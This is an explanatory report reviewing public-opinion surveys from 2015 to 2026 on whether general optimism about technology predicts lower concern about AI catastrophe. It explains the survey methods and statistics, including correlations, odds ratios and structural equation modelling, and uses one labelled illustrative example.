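# Does general optimism about technology predict low concern about AI catastrophe? The survey evidence, 2015 to 2026

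## What the surveys measure and how to read the numbers

Pollsters, academics and governments have been surveying the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, which contain about 1,800 questions. Most of the questions are about AI in general or a particular use, such as medicine or driverless cars. Fewer are about catastrophic AI risk, meaning human extinction or humanity's lasting loss of control to AI systems.

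This report examines whether people who are optimistic about technology in general worry less about AI catastrophe. Surveys repeatedly find that people who think well of science and technology also think well of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports this pattern in all 24 of the country samples it analysed. But a person can think well of AI and still fear that it might cause a catastrophe. A direct test has to ask the same respondents about both technology as a whole and AI catastrophe, and few surveys do. Most of the available evidence uses a related question in place of one of these two, so the meaning of a study's results depends heavily on which substitution it made.

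### Three predictors that studies often merge

A predictor is whatever a researcher uses to forecast people's answers to some other question. The word implies nothing about cause.

General technology optimism is the belief that science and technology as a whole make the world or people's lives better, measured without mentioning AI. In a typical question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, respondents rate whether the world is better or worse off because of science and technology on a scale from 1 to 10. Nisbet and Nisbet's *The Public Face of Science Across the World* averaged this question with two similar ones for 54 countries surveyed between 2010 and 2014, and every country scored about 6 or higher. This kind of optimism is the norm. In the 2006 American data, listed in IHSN's survey catalogue, about 79% of those who gave a number chose 6 or above. To split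 that sample in half, a researcher would have to divide it between 7 and 8, which would classify people who answered 7 as "non-optimists".

Some studies instead measure techno-skepticism, meaning discomfort with new technology and distrust of the motives behind it. This is only roughly the opposite of general technology optimism. Nisbet and Nisbet also built an index of reservations about science, using items such as whether people depend too much on science and not enough on faith, and it correlated only weakly with their optimism index. Many people evidently believe that technology improves life but still have misgivings about it.

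AI-specific optimism is the belief that AI will do more good than harm. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, asked whether AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative; 16% said positive and 40% said negative. This kind of question is much closer to concern about AI catastrophe than a question about technology in general is. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity is very unlikely to call its effect on society positive, so the two answers are correlated partly because the questions overlap, and the correlation is weak evidence about attitudes to technology in general.

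Technology familiarity covers use of technology, training in it and experience with it. A sample question, from the same Pew survey, is whether a person ever uses AI chatbots. Other surveys ask about a computer science degree, or have people rate their own knowledge. Familiarity often stands in for optimism, on the assumption that people who use a thing must like it. The Pew figures make that hard to sustain. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of them expected its effect on society to be negative, against 37% of people aged 50 and over. (This compares age groups. Within each group, users may still be the more hopeful ones.)

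### Four outcomes

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies and criticizes researchers for using words such as "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although they mean different things.

AI acceptance means support for developing or using AI, or willingness to use it oneself. It covers separate decisions, since a person may be willing to consult a chatbot but not to let one decide on a loan. An overall evaluation of AI is an answer to a broad question, such as whether AI is good or bad for humanity. A person's acceptance of AI can differ from their overall evaluation of it. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used chatbots but only 16% expected AI's effect on society to be positive, so at least 33% used chatbots without expecting a positive effect.

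Everyday AI harms include job loss, scams, misinformation, surveillance and bias, none of which threatens humanity's survival. The claim is about the remaining outcome, catastrophic AI risk, which has the least evidence. Most catastrophe scenarios involve artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that could match people at nearly any mental task. Biały and colleagues note, with some surprise, that it was almost absent from the empirical studies in their collection.

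Survey questions about AI catastrophe take at least three forms: how likely it is, how much the respondent worries about it, and whether governments should make preventing it a priority. Someone can reasonably give a high answer to one and a low answer to another. A woman who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% may worry about it a great deal, because everyone's life is at stake, and still want the government to deal with hospitals first. Her neighbour may put the chance at 40% but not worry, because he can do nothing about it.

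Survey respondents can rate a risk as severe without thinking it likely. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2023 poll that asked 400 American voters to rate the probability and impact of a list of AI risks separately. Extinction was among the risks with the highest impact ratings, but not among the eight that voters thought more likely than not. Questions about "concern" are harder to interpret. As Dreksler and colleagues point out, it is often unclear whether respondents are accounting for how unlikely they think the event is, or saying how bad they would feel if it happened.

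This could matter a lot for technology optimism. An optimist might rate catastrophe unlikely because she expects engineers and regulators to work hard to prevent it, and might therefore want that work treated as urgent. Optimism would then be associated with a lower estimated probability of catastrophe but an equal or higher priority on preventing it.

### Correlations, coefficients and odds

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two answers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Zero means no straight-line relation. A negative correlation between optimism and worry means people with higher optimism scores tend to have lower worry scores, and the closer the figure is to −1, the fewer the exceptions.

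A regression coefficient is the average difference in the outcome associated with a one-unit difference in the predictor. Suppose a study measures optimism and worry from 1 to 10 and finds that the coefficient on optimism is −0.3. People who score three points higher on optimism would then score, on average, 0.9 points lower on worry. Researchers usually include several predictors in the same regression, such as age, sex and education alongside optimism. The coefficient on optimism then compares people who are alike on the other measures. This is called an adjusted association. It does not show that optimism reduces worry, because the study may have left out something that affects both, or worry may reduce optimism.

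Raw coefficients depend on the scales, so nobody can directly compare the coefficient for a ten-point optimism question with the one for age in years. The standardised coefficient gets round this by counting in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical distance of people's answers from the average. Nisbet and Nisbet spell out the conversion:

standardised coefficient = raw coefficient × (standard deviation of the predictor ÷ standard deviation of the outcome)

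If optimism has a standard deviation of 2 and worry has one of 3, the −0.3 above becomes a standardized coefficient of −0.3 × 2 ÷ 3 = −0.20. When the regression has only one predictor, this equals the correlation coefficient.

For yes-or-no survey questions, researchers often compare groups using an odds ratio. The odds of worrying are the share who worry divided by the share who do not, so if 60% worry and 40% do not, the odds are 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in a second. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means the first group worries less. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages.

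The share of variance explained is how much of the variation in people's answers the predictors account for statistically. With one predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of −0.20 explains 4%. Although 4% is small, predictors rarely explain a large share of the variation in attitude surveys. When Nisbet and Nisbet used about two dozen personal characteristics and a few national ones to predict scientific optimism itself, their model explained 15% of the variation between individuals within countries and 53% of the differences between countries. National averages remove most of the individual variation that is hard to predict, so a strong pattern across countries doesn't show how strong the link is among individuals.

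### An invented example

In a made-up sample of 1,000 people, half are technology optimists. Of the whole sample, say 50% worry about losing jobs to AI and 10% believe that AI will probably cause human extinction. Optimism has a correlation of −0.20 with both the worry and the belief. All the figures below are made up too.

| | Worry held by 50% | Belief held by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists who hold it | 40% (200 of 500) | 4% (20 of 500) |
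| Non-optimists who hold it | 60% (300 of 500) | 16% (80 of 500) |
| Gap | 20 points | 12 points |
| Non-optimists' share ÷ optimists' share | 1.5 | 4 |
| Odds ratio, optimists against non-optimists | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Correlation | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Variance explained | 4% | 4% |

The two columns have the same correlation but differ in almost every other figure. The link looks weaker for the rare belief when measured in percentage points, but far stronger when measured as a ratio, because non-optimists are four times as likely as optimists to hold that belief. A newspaper headline could accurately report either that ratio or that large majorities of both groups, 96% of optimists and 84% of non-optimists, do not hold the belief.

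The rarity of a belief also limits how strong its correlation with optimism can be. Suppose that no optimist held the extinction belief, so that all 100 believers were non-optimists. The correlation would be only about −0.33, because 400 of the 500 non-optimists would give the same answer as the optimists. For the common worry, the correlation could reach −1. A study may therefore find a weaker correlation for extinction than for job loss simply because fewer people hold the extinction belief.

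### Who answers, and who drops out

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults from its American panel, which it recruits this way by drawing residential addresses at random from across the country. For an online quota sample, a polling firm starts with people who have signed up to take surveys and fills targets for characteristics such as age, sex and region until the sample resembles the population on them. Of 112 studies in the database that Dreksler and colleagues examined, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or similar adjustments, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment.

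Surveys about technology are more exposed to this problem than most, because people who dislike technology are presumably less keen to join an online panel, and quotas for age and sex don't ensure that the sample includes the right number of them. Headline percentages are the most likely to be distorted. Correlations between two answers are often more reliable, but they can also be misleading if the skeptics who didn't join think differently from those who did. Probability samples have a milder version of the same problem, since some of the people selected will refuse to take part.

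Percentages also depend on whom the researchers count. Of Flanders and Nungsari's 40,960 respondents, 19,389 (47%) said AI was good for humanity. But many of the others had never heard of AI or did not know, and among the 33,803 who gave a verdict either way, the share is 57%. Both figures are correct before any weighting, so a gap between 47% in one survey and 57% in another may reflect only different rules for handling "don't know".

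### Why the link might exist, and why it might not

One reason to expect optimism about technology to go with low concern about AI catastrophe is that feelings about a technology affect how dangerous people think it is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people use these feelings as a short-cut, so those who like a technology judge its risks low and its benefits high. They had 54 psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Students who rated an item as more beneficial tended to rate it as less risky. This tendency was weak among students who could take their time (an average correlation of −0.12 across the items) and stronger among those who had about five seconds per rating (−0.37), as one would expect if haste makes people rely more on their feelings.

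Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated a companion experiment with 1,552 people and three technologies. Participants who read that a technology was riskier rated it as less beneficial, and those who read that it was more beneficial rated it as less risky. Reading that its benefits were low, however, did not raise their estimates of its risk. The researchers caution that these results don't prove that feelings cause the pattern, since more deliberate reasoning could also produce it. Both experiments concerned one technology at a time, and neither tested whether a warm feeling about technology in general carries over to AI and then to views about AI catastrophe.

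The other, simpler reason is that people have no experience of advanced AI, so they may reason from technologies they do know. Someone who thinks that electricity, vaccines and the internet made life better, and that most of the alarms about them proved exaggerated, may expect the same of AI. Similarly, Flanders and Nungsari propose that optimism about science predicts views of AI in so many countries because people commonly see AI as one more technological project.

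However, people may treat catastrophe as a separate question. Flanders and Nungsari themselves stress that AI raises its own issues, such as machines making decisions autonomously and people handing authority over to them. Vaccines and electricity never raised the possibility of a technology pursuing aims that its makers could not correct. Someone can believe that science has so far made the world much better on the whole, and still think that this record is no evidence either way about a machine that escapes human control. People who believe technology is powerful might even find such a machine more plausible.

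## Surveys of robots and advanced AI before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2019

The percentages in surveys from 2015 to 2019 are a poor guide to current opinion, because the surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and many respondents barely knew what AI was. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that nearly half of Americans told one pollster in 2017 that they were unfamiliar with AI, and that fewer than half of European Union residents had heard, read or seen anything about it in the previous year. The associations between answers may have changed less, but that is a guess until a newer survey replicates them.

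Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 about AI as a threat to the human race, and Pew asked people in many countries in 2019 and 2020 whether AI was good for society. The most detailed survey of the period came between these polls.

### What Americans expected of advanced AI in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed that survey at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. They published the full results in a report (Zhang and Dafoe 2019) and a shorter account in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2020). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018. It drew a random sample of the adult population, then picked members of its own panel who matched those people on key demographic variables. The sample therefore has the usual weakness of online panels. Zhang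 and Dafoe registered nearly all of their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result.

Respondents read a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, such as translation or diagnosing disease, and then said how much they supported developing it. Forty-one percent supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% did not know.

Respondents also answered questions about high-level machine intelligence. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, they were told that it exists when machines can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human (today)". They were to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people, such as sitting on a jury. Support was lower than for AI in general, with 31% in favour of developing it and 27% against. The median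 respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked respondents to suppose that such machines could exist one day, and to say how good or bad their overall long-run effect on humanity would be. About a quarter expected a good outcome, including 5% who expected an extremely good one. Another 34% expected a harmful outcome, including 12% who chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", which the questionnaire described as possibly meaning human extinction. A further 18% said they did not know. Excluding them, about 15% chose "extremely bad".

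Each respondent picked a single expected outcome, so the 12% is not the public's average estimate of the chance of extinction. Someone who saw a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of great prosperity might well have answered "on balance good". The answer chosen by the 12% also covered any extremely bad outcome and mentioned extinction only as a possibility, so some of them may have expected a terrible future in which people survive.

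Another part of the survey suggested less concern about AI. Each respondent rated five risks from a list of 15, each defined as an event that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Harmful consequences of AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest average likelihood, 45% within ten years. The Center for the Governance of AI suggests that most Americans may not have seen AI as much of a global danger, or may have thought the danger was more than ten years away. It also warns against taking the probabilities literally, because the averages together imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade. Many people may have chosen an answer near the middle of the scale.

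### Programming experience as a stand-in for optimism

Zhang and Dafoe's analysis has no measure of general technology optimism. The closest measures are whether a respondent had a degree in computer science or engineering and whether they had any experience of computer science or programming. People with programming experience had much more favourable views, and 58% of them supported developing AI. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* puts support for high-level machine intelligence at 45% among people with such experience and 23% among people without it.

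Programmers also tend to differ from other people in sex, income and education, so Zhang and Dafoe ran regressions that held these and other characteristics constant. The table below gives some of the coefficients from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. The regression in the last column also held constant how much the respondent supported AI in general.

| Respondent's characteristic | Support for AI | Support for high-level machine intelligence | The same, with support for AI held constant |
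|---|---|---|---|
| Programming experience | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Computer science or engineering degree | 0.05 | Less than 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Male | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Four-year college degree (against high school or less) | 0.18 | Less than 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Income over $100,000 (against under $30,000) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

People with programming experience were 0.36 standard deviations more supportive of high-level machine intelligence than otherwise similar people without such experience. Programming experience had the largest coefficient of any characteristic in the first two columns of the regression table, ahead of sex, income, religion and party.

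These coefficients are only partly standardized, because the predictor, programming experience, is still coded as yes or no. The published percentages imply that a little over a third of the sample had programming experience, which gives the predictor a standard deviation of about 0.48. The fully standardized coefficient is therefore roughly 0.36 × 0.48 = 0.17, which is a modest link, though respectable for an attitude survey.

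Programming experience is a sign of familiarity with technology, though, not optimism about it, and someone who has watched many programs fail may be more nervous than most about giving a program power. The coefficient has several possible explanations, which a regression on background characteristics can't separate. People who already liked technology may have been more likely to learn to program, in which case experience partly reflects optimism. Learning to program may have made AI seem less mysterious. Or programmers may have expected AI to help their careers. The Center for the Governance of AI suggests something like the reverse of this last explanation for other groups, noting that women, people with less education and people on low incomes hold jobs at higher risk of automation.

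The near-zero coefficient for a computing or engineering degree is weak evidence that technical knowledge isn't what made people supportive. If it were, one might expect a degree to predict support beyond what experience predicts. But only 195 respondents had such a degree, and the standard errors (0.09 and 0.10 in the first two regressions) leave room for a real effect in either direction.

The row for four-year college degrees is more relevant to the question of catastrophe. Graduates were clearly more supportive of AI than people with no more than a high-school education, but the two groups were almost equally supportive of high-level machine intelligence. So a characteristic that predicts support for existing AI can fail to predict support for a far more capable kind. Programming experience predicted support for both, and among people equally supportive of AI in general, those with experience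 were more supportive of high-level machine intelligence. This survey can't show whether optimism about technology would predict support for both, as programming experience did, or only for AI in general, as a degree did.

### Whether experience predicted the extinction answer

People can support building a machine and still worry that it will kill everyone. The Center for the Governance of AI reports regressions for support but not for the question about long-run outcomes, whose answers include extinction. Its tables therefore don't show whether people with programming experience chose "extremely bad" less often.

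People with programming experience probably expected better outcomes from high-level machine intelligence on average, but the other results do not prove it. Expected outcome and support had a correlation of 0.69, and support was 22 percentage points higher among people with programming experience, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. When two variables are each positively correlated with a third, they must be positively correlated with each other only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. Here the sum is 0.23² + 0.69², or about 0.53.

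A more favorable average answer from people with programming experience would not show that they were less likely to choose "extremely bad", the extinction answer at the end of the five-point scale. They could have chosen "on balance bad" less often than everyone else and "extremely bad" just as often.

The Center for the Governance of AI itself uses support as evidence about worry at one point. It reports that women were less supportive of high-level machine intelligence than men, and says this bears on the claim that mainly men worry about the risks of advanced AI. This is weak evidence, since a woman might oppose such machines because they would take her job, without thinking about extinction.

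One of the 13 possible AI problems in the survey explicitly involved mass death. This was "critical AI systems failure", an accident involving military systems or critical infrastructure that kills 10% or more of all humans. Each respondent considered five of the 13 problems and rated how likely each was and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. On a scale from 0 to 3, critical systems failure had the lowest average importance of the 13, at 2.47, below even bias in hiring at 2.54. Zhang and Dafoe interpret this to mean that respondents rated the problem as less important because they thought it unlikely, since a tenth of humanity dying would obviously be worse than unfair hiring.

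People with computing or engineering degrees rated all 13 problems as less important than other people did, which is the closest the survey comes to linking technical background with concern about catastrophe. The coefficient in the Center for the Governance of AI's regression is −0.35 on the four-point scale, which is large given that the averages for all 13 problems lie between 2.4 and 2.7. But that figure is for hiring bias, the regression's baseline problem. The gap for critical systems failure could be bigger or smaller, and calculating it requires an extra term that the published table omits for lack of space. The result would also be based on only about 75 of these graduates, because each of the 195 in the survey was shown five of the 13 problems.

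For programming experience, the corresponding coefficient was −0.01. Of these two outcomes, experience therefore predicted only support for AI, while a degree predicted only lower importance ratings. Combining the two measures as "tech experience" would hide this difference. Familiarity also seems an unreliable substitute for optimism, since two measures of it gave different results within a single survey.

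### Fears and approval of related technologies

If people's general feelings about technology shape their views of AI, their attitudes to different technologies should be correlated. Several surveys from these years allow a rough check.

The Chapman Survey of American Fears asked a probability sample of 1,541 American adults about a range of possible fears in May 2015. Four items concerned AI and robots: robots that make their own decisions and act on them, robots replacing people at work, artificial intelligence itself, and people trusting AI to do work. Answers to the four were closely enough related to combine into one score. None of the items mentions extinction, although fear of robots that act on their own decisions is at least close to fear of losing control of them.

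That score correlated with fear of drones at 0.36 and with fear of loneliness at 0.25. Some people presumably report more fear than others about almost everything, which would raise the correlation between any two fears. This probably accounts for part of the link with drones, so the part that reflects a general unease about technology is weaker than 0.36. Sex, age, education, income and employment together explained less than 3% of the variation in the score.

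In *"You're Fired," Says the Robot*, McClure used the same data to study whether "technophobes" also feared unemployment and financial insecurity. He defined technophobes as people who fear robots, AI and technology they do not understand. That definition is reasonable for his purpose, but it cannot be used to test whether unease about technology predicts fear of AI, because it combines the two. The item about technology people do not understand could have measured techno-skepticism if he had kept it separate from the other two.

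In Europe, the Eurobarometer surveys collected far more data on robots. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed face-to-face interviews with 80,396 people in 27 countries, held in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Their individual predictors were sex, age, education and occupation. Their data included no question about technology in general or about catastrophe, so the study can't test whether technology optimism predicts low concern about catastrophe.

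Gnambs and Appel's figures show that people's general view of robots only partly predicts their comfort with a particular one. General appraisal of robots was scored from 0 to 9 using three questions, two of which asked whether people agreed with favourable statements, such as that robots are good for society because they help people. The average in 2017 was 5.8. The average for how comfortable people would feel in a driverless car, also rated from 0 to 9, was 2.9. The correlation between the two measures was 0.37, so people's general view of robots accounted for about 14% of the variation in their comfort with driverless cars. General technology optimism is broader than a view of robots, and an AI catastrophe is further from daily life than a driverless car, so a much stronger link between those two would be surprising.

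### General attitudes to science and innovation

The best early test comes from Spain. Lobera, Fernández Rodríguez and Torres-Albero tried to explain opposition to AI, which they measured by how people assessed its benefits and risks. They used the 2018 edition of a national survey on science and technology by FECYT, a public foundation that promotes science. Interviewers questioned 5,200 long-term residents aged 15 and over at home (FECYT, *IX EPSCYT 2018*, 2018).

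Lobera and colleagues tested whether opposition to AI is better explained by economic factors, such as competing with AI for work or being in a vulnerable position, or by values and general attitudes to science. In their regressions, the economic factors had little or no explanatory power, while values and attitudes to science had stronger effects. People were more likely to oppose AI if they were less disposed towards innovation in general, held egalitarian values or worried about privacy.

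This result supports the first half of the claim, that a person's general outlook on science and technology is related to their overall evaluation of AI. Liking innovation is much closer to general technology optimism than taking a programming course is, though a person may enjoy new things without believing that they improve the world. The study is also evidence against the idea that attitudes to AI mostly reflect whose job is at risk, one of the possible explanations for the American pattern.

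Lobera and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.65 between attitudes to AI and attitudes to robots in the workplace. They propose that people use a mental shortcut and judge both as examples of an "intelligent machine". If so, many respondents were judging intelligent machines in general and had no view specific to AI. A high correlation can also arise when a questionnaire asks similar questions about similar topics.

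In Spain, outright pessimism about technology was too rare to explain most of the concern about AI. La Moncloa (2018), the Spanish government's press office, reported that only 5.7% of survey respondents thought science and technology did more harm than good, while 38.4% saw much or considerable risk in AI. Even if all of the 5.7% saw such risk, they would make up less than 15% of the people who did. General outlook could still be associated with concern about AI, because people who were lukewarm about science may have worried more than enthusiasts did.

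*Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, 2020) examined how anxiety about AI relates to technology readiness, a person's general inclination to take up new technology. Psychologists divide readiness into contributors, such as optimism, and inhibitors, such as discomfort and insecurity. The inhibitors are close to techno-skepticism. People with stronger inhibitors were more anxious about AI, including about learning to use it and losing jobs to it. But Lemay and colleagues doubt that making people readier for technology would do much to calm them. They think AI anxiety also comes from practical consequences of automation and from popular stories about killer robots and artificial general intelligence.

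Only the Spanish and technology-readiness studies tested whether a general disposition towards technology or innovation predicts attitudes to AI, and both found that it does. Neither tested whether it predicts belief in extinction or loss of control. Zhang and Dafoe did ask about extinction, but their closest measure to optimism was familiarity, and they published no breakdown of the answer, so their survey only suggests a link. The Chapman data are weaker evidence of a link, and the Eurobarometer analysis did not test for one.

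## A 2021 American survey of techno-skepticism and support for AI

Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about technology in general, so they had to rely on programming experience. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured techno-skepticism directly. In May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT's release, they surveyed an online quota sample of 3,524 American adults. The sample may include too few people who are uncomfortable with technology. In April and May they also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate course on AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Most of these students had jobs in computing or another technical field.

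### What the survey asked

Before any mention of AI, respondents rated four statements about technology, which were in substance:

- New technologies serve profit more than they improve people's lives
- I worry about "where all this technology is leading"
- Technology is now "dangerous and unmanageable"
- New technologies make me uncomfortable

The statement about profits is close to the reverse of general technology optimism. The others are about unease, which optimists can also feel. A low score therefore identifies someone with few misgivings, who is probably, but not necessarily, an optimist. The phrase "dangerous and unmanageable" also nearly describes loss of control, so if a later survey found that this scale predicted fear of an AI takeover, part of the link might exist only because the two measures overlap.

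The survey measured three other values, again with four statements each. Individualism is the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarianism is support for more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or political power. General risk aversion is a tendency to avoid risks in everyday life.

Respondents then read a short definition of AI, with examples such as spam filters and software that diagnoses skin cancer. They answered five questions: whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it. They then answered the same questions about particular applications. Each member of the public saw three of the six applications below, each with a two-sentence description of its possible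 benefits and harms.

| Application | Benefit in the description | Concern in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Police know better where to send officers | More arrests in minority neighbourhoods, with no fall in crime |
| Labour automation | Less tedious work and higher living standards | Unemployment and inequality |
| Medical diagnosis | Earlier and more accurate detection of disease | Wrong results that doctors cannot explain |
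| Automated vehicles | Fewer accidents caused by human error | Malfunctions and hacking |
| Personalisation | News, social media and products chosen for the user | Lost privacy, misinformation and polarisation |
| Autonomous weapons | Better national security, fewer troops in danger | Dangerous weapons and a reckless arms race |

The weapons description comes closest to catastrophe, since an arms race could end in one. But respondents said whether they supported such weapons and their regulation, not how likely they thought a disaster was. None of the questions that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe concerns human extinction, loss of control to AI, or machines much more capable than those of 2021. The study's outcomes are AI-specific optimism (the two questions about benefit), AI acceptance, and support for governing AI.

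### How structural equation modelling works

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with structural equation modelling, which estimates several regressions together and allows some variables to be hidden traits that no single question measures well.

The first step is to infer the trait from the answers. Agreement with any one statement is a noisy sign of techno-skepticism. A woman might agree that new technologies are mostly about profit because she distrusts large companies, though she loves gadgets. The model therefore splits each answer into two parts:

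answer = loading × techno-skepticism + noise

A statement's loading measures how strongly it reflects the trait. What the four answers have in common counts as techno-skepticism, and the rest counts as noise. Noise weakens correlations, so correlations with the hidden trait are usually stronger than those with the raw answers. Comparisons with a survey that used a single question need to allow for this.

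The second step is to draw paths between the variables. In this model, paths run from the four values and from demographic characteristics to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support. With one value and one kind of benefit, the equations would be:

perceived benefit = a × techno-skepticism + error

support = c × techno-skepticism + b × perceived benefit + error

Techno-skepticism is linked to support both directly (c) and indirectly through perceived benefit (a × b), so the total link is c + a × b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is −0.4, b is 0.5 and c is −0.2, all in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation more skeptical than average would then expect 0.4 less benefit from AI, which goes with 0.2 less support. The direct link accounts for another 0.2, so their support would be 0.4 lower in total.

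Software then searches for the set of paths that best reproduces the correlations in the data. Fit statistics measure the remaining mismatch between the model and the data. To test whether a group of paths matters, researchers can delete it, re-estimate the model and see how much worse it fits.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume that the paths run from people's values to their views of AI, not the reverse. They argue that values draw on experience from many parts of life, and that AI was too small a part of public debate to change them. They acknowledge that a model with different paths can imply the same correlations, so the data cannot confirm this assumption. It was reasonable in 2021 but would be harder to defend today, when AI is constantly in the news and may itself be why someone worries about "where all this technology is leading".

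### What techno-skepticism predicted

Techno-skeptics tended to be less supportive of using AI, after adjusting for the other three values (individualism, egalitarianism and general risk aversion), age, sex, race, education, income, type of job, politics and whether people lived in a city. Those three values all tended to go with more support.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show the separate paths on a chart without printing the numbers, and describe the four values together as strongly predictive. The sizes on the chart are not all comparable, because the four values are measured in standard deviations, age and politics in steps on five-level scales, and sex as a yes-or-no variable.

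The paper does give figures for the four values as a group. The researchers deleted all 20 paths from the values to the five outcomes and re-estimated the model.

| Outcome | Variance explained by the full model | Without the value paths |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
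| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The overall fit was also worse without the values. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect score and 0.90 a common minimum, fell from 0.903 to 0.822. The typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implied rose from 0.034 to 0.094. So the values add a good deal to what demographics can predict, and for four of the five outcomes, including them more than doubles the variance the model explains. We can't tell from these figures how much of this is due to techno-skepticism and how much to the other three values.

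The exception is support for using AI, where removing the value paths made almost no difference. Perceived benefit stayed in the model and accounted for most of its predictive power, because people who expect AI to be beneficial nearly always support its use. This doesn't mean values are unrelated to support, since in the full model about half of the total effect of values and demographics on support ran through perceived benefit.

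The percentages need some caution. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues deleted the paths from perceived benefit to support, the explained variance in support for use rose from 47% to 77%. Removing predictors from an ordinary regression can never increase the explained variance. It probably increased here because perceived benefit and support are strongly correlated, and without a path between them the model could reproduce that correlation only by inflating the paths from values and demographics. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise caution about the support-for-use figure, because the full model reproduced that variable rather poorly.

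People with egalitarian values were more likely to oppose AI in Lobera and colleagues' Spanish survey, but more likely to support it in this American one. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that some people may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. The two studies may also have measured egalitarianism differently. In both countries, though, people who were less positive about innovation or technology in general were also less positive about AI.

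Surprisingly, cautious people were more supportive of AI than bold people who were equally techno-skeptical. Among the American public, caution and techno-skepticism tended to go together, so cautious people as a whole may not have been more supportive of AI. The finding suggests that techno-skepticism is more than ordinary caution, because otherwise the two traits would have predicted support in the same direction.

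Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost any statement. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured individualism and egalitarianism using only positively worded statements, so habitual agreers would score high on both and might also agree that AI should be used. The data show some sign of this, because individualism and egalitarianism were more clearly opposed once the researchers dropped about the least attentive quarter of the public sample, although most other results barely changed. But habitual agreement can't explain the result for techno-skepticism. Agreeing with any of its four statements also raises the score, so habitual agreement would make techno-skeptics look more supportive of AI. They were less supportive, so the true negative link between techno-skepticism and support for AI may be somewhat stronger than the estimate.

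### Differences between the six applications

The public's support for using and governing AI was much the same across the six applications. The students distinguished between them far more, strongly favouring medical diagnosis and automated vehicles but not weapons or predictive policing. In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered in advance, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that each value was generally linked to support for use in the same direction in every application. So the techno-skeptics' lower support does not seem to come from one or two alarming uses, such as weapons.

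Most of the variation they highlight involves other predictors. Older and more conservative people were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and weapons. The effect of egalitarianism also differed between those two applications and most of the others. Older people were much warier of automated vehicles and recommendation systems than of medical diagnosis.

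The public may have answered so uniformly because most people had a single opinion of AI and applied it to everything. Lobera and colleagues' "intelligent machine" shortcut would work in a similar way. If so, a person's outlook on technology might well extend to questions about catastrophe. But the survey's format could also have produced some of the uniformity, since each member of the public answered the same five questions four times, although the pattern did persist among attentive respondents. Every description in the survey also set a benefit against a concern, so an optimist could reasonably decide that the benefit was larger, whereas a question about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity offers no benefit to weigh.

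### Support for using AI and support for governing it

Perceived benefit to oneself and society strongly predicted support for using AI but was much less related to support for governing it. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the paths from perceived benefit to support from their model, the explained variance in support for careful management fell only from 23.5% to 22.0%, and in support for government regulation from 20.1% to 19.0%.

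The students were about half a standard deviation less techno-skeptical than the public. On five-point scales, they scored 1.17 points higher on support for using AI, but also 0.28 points higher on support for managing it carefully, and the two groups were practically equal on support for government regulation. The students were also younger, richer, better educated and mostly male, so the differences can't be attributed to their comfort with technology alone.

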